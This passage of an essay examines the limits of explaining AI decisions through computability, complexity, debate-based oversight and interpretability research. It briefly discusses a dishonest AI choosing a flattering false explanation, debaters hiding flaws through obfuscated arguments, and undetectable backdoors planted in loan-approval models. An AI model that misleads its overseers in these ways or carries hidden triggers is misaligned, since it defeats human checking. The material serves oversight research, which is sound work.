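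Undecidability is more of a problem for claim 2, because an explanation has to cover other cases. "The program refuses anyone whose debts exceed their income" might cover infinitely many applicants, and for some programs a statement like this could be true but unprovable. People would then have a well-tested generalisation without a proof, as they do in physics. That should not trouble Deutsch, who doesn't think explanations need proofs.

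Gregory Chaitin proved a related theorem about compression. Every formal system has a limit, and nobody can use the system to prove that a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints it) exceeds that limit. Suppose someone could use the system to prove that a string has no program shorter than a million bits. A short program could then list all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print its string. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the proof must have been wrong.

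Almost all long strings are incompressible, but beyond a certain length, nobody can prove that a particular string is. This is a problem for Yampolskiy, because nobody could prove that a large enough network has no shorter description. It is also a problem for researchers who fail to find a shorter description, because they may never know whether to keep looking.

### Understanding what nobody can calculate

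In reply to arguments from undecidability, Deutsch has said that people can understand an undecidable function without being able to evaluate it. The busy beaver function is an example. For each n, it gives the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an online group of researchers and amateurs proved that the fifth is 47,176,870.

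No program can calculate every value of the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a Turing machine of a given size can take before halting when started on a blank tape. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, because any machine still running after that number of steps would never halt. As with the Ackermann function, a person can follow this reasoning without calculating the values.

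So something undecidable can still be comprehensible, but Deutsch's reply applies to the function as a whole. Someone could understand the function perfectly without knowing why a particular five-state machine takes 47 million steps to stop. An AI's decision may be more like that machine's run, which has a complete trace and might or might not have a shorter explanation.

### Bigger minds and stronger machines

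Yampolskiy repeats an argument from his earlier work on the range of possible minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some other minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle, a person can't have a separate mental state for each state of a much larger mind. Yampolskiy concludes from this that people could never fully understand such a mind.

A person can understand something without having a separate thought for each of its states. A car's mileage counter with a trillion wheels would have a number of possible readings equal to a one followed by a trillion zeros. On Deutsch's rough figure of 100 gigabytes for the brain's capacity, the number of possible brain states is a one followed by only about 240 billion zeros. Yet a child can understand the counter, in which each wheel moves forward by one whenever the wheel to its right goes from 9 to 0. The child can't picture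 every reading, but requiring that would again be a demand for completeness.

Yampolskiy's comparison with automata comes from a hierarchy of simple machines that Chomsky described in the 1950s. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can't reliably check whether brackets match however long the text is, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of open brackets. A machine that can also keep a stack of notes can do this. Yampolskiy suggests that people are to a superintelligence as the weaker machine is to the stronger one.

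But a person can keep written notes. Yampolskiy grants that people would be in the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time, and that no real machine has infinite memory. His remaining argument is that people can hold about seven items in working memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. This difference is a reason to doubt claim 4, but it doesn't prove claim 3 false.

He also proposes that humans cannot grasp concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. This assumes that each concept requires a minimum IQ, which is what Deutsch and his critics disagree about.

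### The question an agent gets wrong

Attempts to apply Gödel's theorems to the human mind usually assume that people reason without error. In a formal system, every statement follows from a single contradiction, so these attempts fail if the reasoner is even slightly inconsistent. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) presents a theorem that avoids this assumption.

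One theorem concerns an agent A, which may be a person or a machine, and a piece of software S. If A can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliably S solves halting problems, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve them. That is, there is some halting problem that A answers correctly, with a proof, and S does not.

So if a program could solve every halting problem people can solve, people could not prove those facts about its reliability. This limit could apply to a superintelligence, and it matters to a regulator who wants a mathematical guarantee before licensing a machine to run a power grid for a year.

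But the theorem doesn't concern explaining a single decision. A teacher can explain how a pupil reached one answer without proving anything about the pupil's answers in general. Charlesworth used the word "understand" when he first published the theorem in 2006 and later removed it for clarity. To get from proof to understanding, he relies on the computer scientist Donald Knuth's view that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer.

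Charlesworth's 2019 article contains a related theorem that is easier to picture. Suppose a program accurately simulates all of Alice's answers to questions. Someone uses it to build a machine that asks the simulated Alice whether the machine itself will ever stop. If she says it will, it runs forever, and if she says it won't, it stops. If she never answers, it keeps waiting. The real Alice can't give the right answer to this question however clever she is, but Bob can, once he has heard her answer.

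Charlesworth points out that groups of people and any AI also have this blind spot. Yampolskiy infers from Charlesworth's work that a system that can't comprehend itself can't explain itself. But Alice's blind spot doesn't stop her from explaining why she took an umbrella this morning. Even if an AI couldn't explain one of its own decisions, somebody else might be able to.

### Definitions and proofs

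Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a string contains, not how hard it is to understand. José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado made this point in 1998, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. They proposed k-comprehensibility as a separate measure of how hard it is to find a good explanation of a string. A program can check whether a string is comprehensible at a given k, but no program can calculate k for every string.

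*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes an intelligence test, based on similar ideas, that asks people to continue a series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It continues with g because it alternates between one series going backwards and another going forwards in steps of two. The difficulty depends on the length of a program that generates the series, plus the logarithm of its running time. In early experiments, difficulty correlated with how well people did, and their scores correlated with their IQ results.

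So a formal measure can predict which short puzzles people find hard, but it would probably fail for a neural network. Even if training AlphaZero took 10²³ operations, the logarithm of that number would add only about 76 bits to the length of the training program, and AlphaZero's weights would still count as fairly simple.

More importantly, a definition of comprehensibility doesn't establish that any AI's decisions are too hard for people to understand. Brcic and Yampolskiy recognise this in a table of impossibility results, where they list k-incomprehensibility as not proven, "just definitions". They mark both of Yampolskiy's own results as not proven and Charlesworth's theorem as proven, with a note that the theorem takes comprehension to mean producing a proof.

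The survey also criticises both of Yampolskiy's definitions for not specifying how to measure accuracy, and calls the second's notion of understanding vague. Yampolskiy co-wrote this survey, which classes unexplainability and incomprehensibility as unproven, two years after he presented both as impossibility results.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also sketch a proof of their own that any decision fits several explanations simpler than its trace, so a dishonest AI can offer the one that makes it look best. This is a serious practical problem, but their sketch assumes that the listener can only compare the explanation with the decision. Someone who has the program can change the inputs, run it again and catch many false explanations.

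### How wrong a short explanation has to be

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) returns to Kolmogorov complexity and asks how much accuracy people lose by simplifying. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, if the shortest program for g is shorter than the shortest program for f by more than a fixed amount, g must give the wrong output for at least one input. If g were right about every input, its shortest program would also compute f, which is impossible because that program is shorter than any program that computes f.

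The theorem guarantees only one mistake, so g could be wrong about one of the language model's 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs and right about all the others. The proof deals with the size of the worst mistake, not how often mistakes happen, so it doesn't support Rao's conclusion that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. A bank regulator might accept an explanation that fails once in a billion cases, but the operators of a power grid might not if the one failure could be a blackout and nobody knew which input would cause it.

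Rao also considers a function that assigns yes or no at random to each of 2ⁿ inputs. Rao's theorem is that, almost certainly, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. As stated, this is false. An explanation could list three-quarters of the table and, for all the remaining inputs, give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be wrong about at most half of the remaining quarter, or an eighth of all inputs. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length.

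Even the corrected theorem is about random functions, whereas a trained network is useful because its decisions follow regularities in the world. Rao suggests that complex systems may still behave almost randomly for some kinds of input, which is plausible but needs evidence from actual systems.

When outputs vary smoothly with inputs, Rao divides the space of possible inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. If an application consists of 1,000 numbers and the range of each is divided into ten intervals, the grid has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Rao points out that real data usually occupy a much smaller region. If the applications vary in only ten independent ways, about 10¹⁰ cells are enough.

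A lookup table with ten billion cells would not explain much. A description of one small region can be far shorter. The output hardly changes near any one applicant, so the bank could truthfully report that it would have refused anyone almost identical. That statement is brief and accurate, but it doesn't tell the applicant what to change. Causal and counterfactual explanations could, but Rao leaves them to future research.

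## How much effort an explanation can take

Even if no theorem rules out explaining an AI's decision, explaining it may take more effort than anyone can give. Someone has to find the explanation, check that it is true and understand it, and one of these tasks can be far harder than the others. For example, Zagier's proof about sums of two squares is easy to check but hard to understand.

Suppose the host of a party wants to divide 100 guests between two rooms, but knows of 300 trios who will argue if all three are in the same room, so each trio has to be split up. Each guest can go in either room, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to divide them. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. But if somebody proposes a division, the host can check it in a few hundred steps by going through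 the trios.

The number of cases grows exponentially, because every extra guest doubles it. The work in other tasks grows only polynomially, like a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. If every guest shakes hands with every other, doubling the number of guests roughly quadruples the number of handshakes. Computer scientists generally regard polynomial tasks as manageable and large exponential ones as hopeless.

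The host's problem is in NP, the class of problems for which anyone can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete, which means a fast method for solving every case of it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If no division works, there may also be no quick way for the host to prove that to anyone.

### Asking a network for reasons

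Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would have got it accepted. The editor might instead give a sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like, such as having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Or the editor might say how often the software accepts papers with certain features. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these questions are for three kinds of model:

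| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features does the model accept? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

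"Fast" means in polynomial time. A coNP-complete question is as hard as showing that the party has no workable division, and a #P-complete one is as hard as counting the workable divisions. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete question would probably stay hard even with a machine that solved every NP problem instantly.

A linear model adds up points for and against. To find the smallest change that reverses its decision, someone only has to reverse features in order, starting with the one that contributed most to the decision. Networks are harder because they can imitate any logical circuit. Someone could build a network that reads a list of room assignments and accepts only lists that split up every trio. If a list puts all 100 guests in one room, the network rejects it, and finding a change that would make the network accept it means solving the host's problem.

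Yet the rejection is easy to explain. The network accepts only lists that split up every trio, and this list split up none of them. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the network's answer to any other list. Decision trees are also among the easiest models to follow, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that some explanations of supposedly interpretable models take too much computation to be practical. So a question about a decision can be intractable even when people understand the decision well.

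Explaining a model's decisions in general can also be easier than explaining a single one. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for features that are usually enough to determine a model's decisions, on average across a fixed set of data. Their method starts with all the features and drops them one at a time as long as the rest are good enough. This works in polynomial time even for neural networks, because knowing an extra feature never makes the average worse. For a single decision, such as an applicant's refusal, an extra feature can make the explanation worse, and finding the same kind of reason is NP-hard.

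### Finding the neurons that matter

Researchers who look inside a network often try to find a circuit, a small part of the network that produces some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show that finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's answer to one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is also NP-hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer, or a small set that every working circuit draws on.

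The difficulty remains even in a shallow network. Adolfi and colleagues also considered five kinds of approximation, such as accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one or using a method that works only with high probability. Under standard assumptions, none of them makes the search for the smallest circuit tractable.

Some more modest searches are fast. Running pictures of dogs and cats through the network is enough to find neurons that respond strongly to every dog picture and weakly to every cat picture. It is also easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The whole network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't, so removing neurons in a fixed order must break the behaviour at some point. Repeatedly halving the range in which this happens locates such a removal among a million neurons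 in about 20 tests. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, but it could still be most of the network.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why a popular method that removes one component at a time gives interesting but unreliable results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose one component of a circuit computes the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of those two leaves the other uncancelled and spoils the answer, so both seem essential, even though removing them together does no harm.

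Checking a circuit can also take a long time. Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in small image-recognition networks. On a standard set of photographs, a method that tested samples took about a quarter of a second per circuit, but fewer than half of its circuits still matched the network across all slight changes to the images. A method that proved the match took about 50 minutes per circuit. It always succeeded, and its circuits were only slightly larger.

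For language models, researchers often study a simpler stand-in for part of the network. In one example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), the stand-in's most active features suggest that a request is about cultivating a pathogen. After the request is reworded slightly, the most active ones suggest that it is about workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff can prove limits on how far a stand-in departs from the original, but only one layer at a time, because their tools can't yet handle a whole language model. Most methods for finding circuits explain only a single token, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), whereas an AI agent may write thousands before it acts.

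Checking which inputs a program's decisions depend on can take much less computation when the program's structure is known. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that checking whether decisions ever depend on a particular input is coNP-complete. One example is a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every answer, but across all 4.3 billion possible images the program needs 15. Simas could establish this without trying every image because the program was a decision tree, which sorts the possible images into large groups and gives each group one answer.

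Even the smallest circuit might not explain much. In Hofstadter's domino computer, someone could identify the fewest dominoes that give the right result for 641 and still not realise that the machine tests for primes. Someone else might guess that it does without finding those dominoes. The results of Adolfi and colleagues are therefore compatible with Deutsch's view that people find explanations by guessing and criticising, but on standard assumptions they rule out a fast automatic method that always finds the smallest circuit.

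### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result with much less effort than running it step by step. His favourite example, Rule 30, fills in rows of black and white cells. The colour of each new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if either the left one is black or at least one of the other two is, but not both. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a triangle whose central column looks random. Wolfram suspected that there was no shortcut to the millionth cell in that column, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling a version of the question.

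In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies the idea to neural networks. He thinks training picks out computations that happen to do the job, much as someone might build a wall from irregular stones that fit. He therefore sees no reason to expect a readable account of how a trained network works. If he is right, there could be a complete trace of a decision but no more general explanation of it, so claim 1 would be true and claim 2 false.

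An irreducible process can still have regularities. From the third row on, every row of Rule 30 starts with two black cells and a white one, because those three cells depend only on the first three cells of the row above and the white space beyond them. So we can tell how the billionth row begins without working out the rows before it. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules that described the blocks' behaviour. They succeeded for most of the 256 rules of this type, including one that is a universal computer, but not for Rule 30.

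Wolfram accepts that irreducible processes contain "pockets" of reducibility, but a given decision may not depend on any of them. If a bank approved its millionth loan only when the millionth cell in the central column was black, knowing how each row begins would not help the applicant. The applicant could still understand that the bank was using a fixed rule to make an arbitrary choice. Wolfram gives a reason to expect networks with no short rule behind their decisions, but he doesn't show how common such networks are.

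### How a weak judge can check a strong solver

People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found, even when there is no short proof to read. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. If the friend can see a difference, she can always say whether he swapped them, but otherwise she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

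This is an interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover who may be lying. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that a checker with polynomial time and random numbers can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a similar idea to supervise AI. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They argue over smaller and smaller parts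 until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they ran into in experiments with human debaters. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. He knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false but can't tell which, and Alice may not know either.

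In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks her argument into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the mistake. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If one of four subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 25 per cent chance of being false. Alice can't reliably point to an error in those estimates, so she gains little from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can make such estimates with effort comparable to Alice's, as long as she makes only a few subclaims at a time. Their bound on his effort includes a factor of about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

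An honest Alice also needs an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A long chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right is much more fragile, and Alice may lose with such an argument even if it is correct. (A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of this condition, which had caused an error in the main theorem.)

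### Being convinced and understanding

The colour-blind man gets excellent evidence that the balls differ, but he still can't see the difference. Likewise, a judge who checks the version of a library may reach the right verdict on a piece of software without knowing how it works. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate, hopes that each answer will instead rest on something a human "fully understood". That may be too much to ask, because *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that an argument short enough for an AI to judge may become so long when spelled out for people that not even an AI could write it down.

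Debate is also usually about whether an answer is right, which is a matter of justification. Two AIs could convince a judge that a bank should refuse a loan, for reasons that had nothing to do with why the bank's program refused it. But they could instead debate the cause. One might claim that the program refused the loan because of the applicant's debts, and the other could look for a case where changing the debts made no difference. If the second AI found no such case, the judge would have a well-tested explanation, and could understand it if it was short enough. So debate could make explanations much easier to check, but it wouldn't make a long explanation easier to understand.

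### Whether exponential time matters in principle

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks philosophers pay too little attention to the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he discusses a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation. The machine is possible in the abstract, but its exponentially large table would not fit in the observable universe. If people could explain an AI's decision only by an exponential search, the decision would be explicable "in principle" in a similar sense to that in which the machine is possible.

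Deutsch accepts that such searches exist. A travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and he told Patel that many of these problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He counts this as a limit of speed, which an AI with the same computers would share. That is a good answer to the worry that an AI could do searches that people can't, but adding hardware helps little with exponential problems. If the party's host had a computer a million times faster, it could search all the cases for a guest list only 20 people longer.

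Others reply that results like these describe the worst case. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) defines a problem's complexity as the most resources it could need, and most cases may need far less. In 2006, for example, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and programs routinely find routes that are nearly the shortest. Hadad and colleagues also rely on an NP-complete step that modern software often completes quickly.

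This reply is convincing about routes but less so about networks. Adolfi and colleagues concede that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. However, they leave open whether a circuit that only approximately reproduces the network's output would be easier to find. Researchers often settle for such a circuit, and it might be good enough for an explanation that allows exceptions.

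If time doesn't count, as in Deutsch's argument from universality, complexity results threaten only claim 4, which sets a limit of one lifetime. If people must be able to finish the work, as Aaronson's argument suggests, the results also threaten claim 3. On either view, they don't threaten claim 1, because recording a computation takes little more work than running it, or claim 2, because an explanation can exist even if nobody has time to find it. If hard cases are rare, claims 3 and 4 may hold for most decisions, which is weaker than holding for every decision.

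Someone can also make a decision hard to explain on purpose. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described how a dishonest contractor could train a loan program with a secret back door. Anyone with the contractor's key could get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application. For some simple kinds of network, on standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank couldn't feasibly detect the back door even by studying all the weights. The explanation of such an approval would take a minute to understand, and the contractor could easily show that it was true, but nobody else could be expected to find it.

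## What has been explained inside neural networks

The owners of a neural network can read every weight, but they usually can't explain why the network made a particular decision. A weight records how strongly one unit affects another, but it doesn't show what either unit represents. Training doesn't label the units, and it may spread one idea across many units or use one unit for several ideas.

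Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this gap using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying any machine that processes information. The top level is what the machine computes and why, the middle level is the method it uses, and the bottom level is the physical process that carries it out. For Hofstadter's dominoes, these would be testing whether a number is prime, trying possible divisors, and dominoes knocking each other over. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network at the bottom level, where it multiplies tables of numbers, but much less about the other two.

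Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on cases that were not in its training data, contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the Explanatory View. Data taken from the world reflects the world's regularities, and a network can generalise only by picking up some of them, which leaves structure in its weights. The explanation is the computation the network performs with the concepts it has learned, and researchers have to extract it rather than make one up.

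Under a strict definition, a faithful explanation must match the network's internal activity layer by layer, as well as its final answers.

They support their view with an argument that philosophers have long made about science. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle for navigation to work so well if the theory were nowhere near true. Likewise, it would be a miracle for a network to keep predicting new cases correctly if nothing inside it corresponded to the world.

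The argument makes it likely that there is an explanation to find, but not that it is short or unified. A network could succeed by using thousands of small regularities, each with its own reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Elton went further in 2020, citing evidence that networks mostly fill in the gaps between their training examples instead of learning general principles. If a network refused a loan in this way, the best explanation might be a list of similar applicants.

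### What explanatory optimism requires

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the next step explanatory optimism. Its strong form is the view that people could understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. The weak form limits this to most of the important behaviour. The strong form is close to claim 3, that people with tools or enhancements could understand the explanation of every decision.

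Both forms of the conjecture apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone defines it, the conjecture is hard to test, because a defender could claim that any system nobody understands belongs to a different class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the conjecture as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. If most of what matters in a network were beyond human understanding, researchers could never explain it to anyone. Researchers therefore have good reason to care whether the conjecture is true, but this isn't evidence for it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for its truth.

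The main threat they consider is "alien concepts", which a network needs for its decisions but nobody can translate into human terms. There may be few of these if all capable systems end up with similar concepts. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that solve the same hard task are more likely to resemble each other. It proves that, for some common types of network, a simple linear mapping relates the internal states of two minimal solutions to the same hard task. But nobody has shown that brains and language models are minimal solutions to the same task. Even without shared concepts, explanatory optimism could be true if people could learn the machine's concepts from a good explanation.

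An explanation would also have to be reasonably short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network. If the length grew as the square root of the number of parameters, the explanation of a trillion-parameter model would be a million characters long, which someone could read in about 11 hours. Growth as the 0.9 power would also meet the condition, but the explanation would then be 63 billion characters long and take about 80 years to read without a break. Explanatory optimism could therefore be true even if claim 4, which allows an unmodified person one lifetime, were false.

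### Whether surprising behaviour always has a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, believes something similar about neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would, so something about its structure should explain why. Eric Neyman turned this belief into a precise conjecture in the Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

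The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are circuits of logic gates whose output always determines the input. A reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

A circuit that shuffled its inputs at random would almost never have this property. When n is 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns zeros at the end of the input into ones.

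Neyman conjectures that there is a verifier V, a program that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and a string of advice, and accepts or rejects them. It meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit that has property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, since it should point out the structure that gives the circuit its property. It doesn't have to be a proof, because V may wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject all of those, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. That equality would mean that the party's host could always get a short proof that no division of the guests works.

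An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 for every input. Neyman gave it up partly because V could test a few random inputs without any advice. If the circuit output 1 on all of them, that would have been enough to convince V, even if nobody knew why it did.

If the conjecture is true, there is always evidence for this kind of surprising behaviour that is much shorter than a check of every input. That would make claim 2 more plausible for trained networks, at least by analogy. It wouldn't help with a single unsurprising decision. If a network refuses half of all loans, one refusal isn't a surprising coincidence, so Gowers's principle doesn't imply that there is a reason for it.

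The conjecture also doesn't bear on claims 3 and 4, because only a program has to accept the advice. Neyman acknowledges that the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The Alignment Research Center isn't looking for explanations that people can understand, because it doesn't think anyone can safely assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable.

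Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. If it is false, some circuits have the property without any short advice that would distinguish them from random ones. Neyman writes that the organisation might then lose faith that networks are explainable even in its own sense, although the conjecture's wording could also be at fault. If it is true, Neyman thinks the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The organisation has since adopted a more concrete goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs.

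### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have had their clearest success with a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They had trained it on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

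The network turns each number into an angle, as if it were marking the hour on the clock face. It then combines the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which give it the position of the sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. So the network uses several clock faces at once, and on each of them one hour moves the hand by a different amount. A wrong answer that does well on one face does badly on others, and when the network adds up the scores, the right answer is clearly ahead.

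Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. The network failed when they removed the few clock faces they had identified, but it did just as well when they removed everything else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the account as an example of an explanation that is faithful to a network's internal steps.

Unlike the domino computer, this network had no designer who chose its method, but its decisions have an explanation as general as "because 641 is prime". Claim 2 can therefore be true of a grown system. The example also shows that a network can do more than fill in gaps between training examples. But this network had a single task with a neat mathematical solution, and the task of a bank's loan program probably has no such solution.

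Researchers can go wrong even on small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how two teams studying a more complicated kind of algebra each published a seemingly valid explanation of the same model, but the mechanisms contradicted each other. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) later gave a fuller account that drew on both and used it to prove that many such networks are highly accurate, which they couldn't do with either earlier explanation.

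### Tracing what a language model does

Language models are much larger and do many things at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Many of the model's neurons, the units that do much of its processing, seemed to respond to unrelated things, so the researchers used the method of a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to train a substitute for the neurons with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

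For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features affected one another and kept only the most important features. The graph describes the stand-in model, so they checked it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

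The model adds 36 and 59 using two routes at the same time. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results and answers 95.

The explanation of the second route also covers cases that don't look like sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active when the model is about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone who understood the feature could have predicted that result, but a trace of the original sum would not have suggested it.

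These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers also took the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, as given and did not explain it. We can't infer from the figure of a quarter how many of the model's decisions have explanations, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying.

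Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per token, understanding a thousand-token answer would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Such an explanation would satisfy claim 4 if every token had an informative graph.

### What single neurons do

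Researchers turned to substitutes for neurons because the neurons themselves seemed too tangled to interpret. In 2023 an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in a language model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field misread the evidence.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes much of the apparent messiness of neural networks to weak tools and the design of early networks. Another cause is that a neuron's job grows in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, suggests that about 90 per cent of its neurons' roles centre on one main job and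 7 per cent on two related jobs. Cammarata counts 2 to 4 per cent as not yet understood, but adds that these numbers depend on what counts as a single job.

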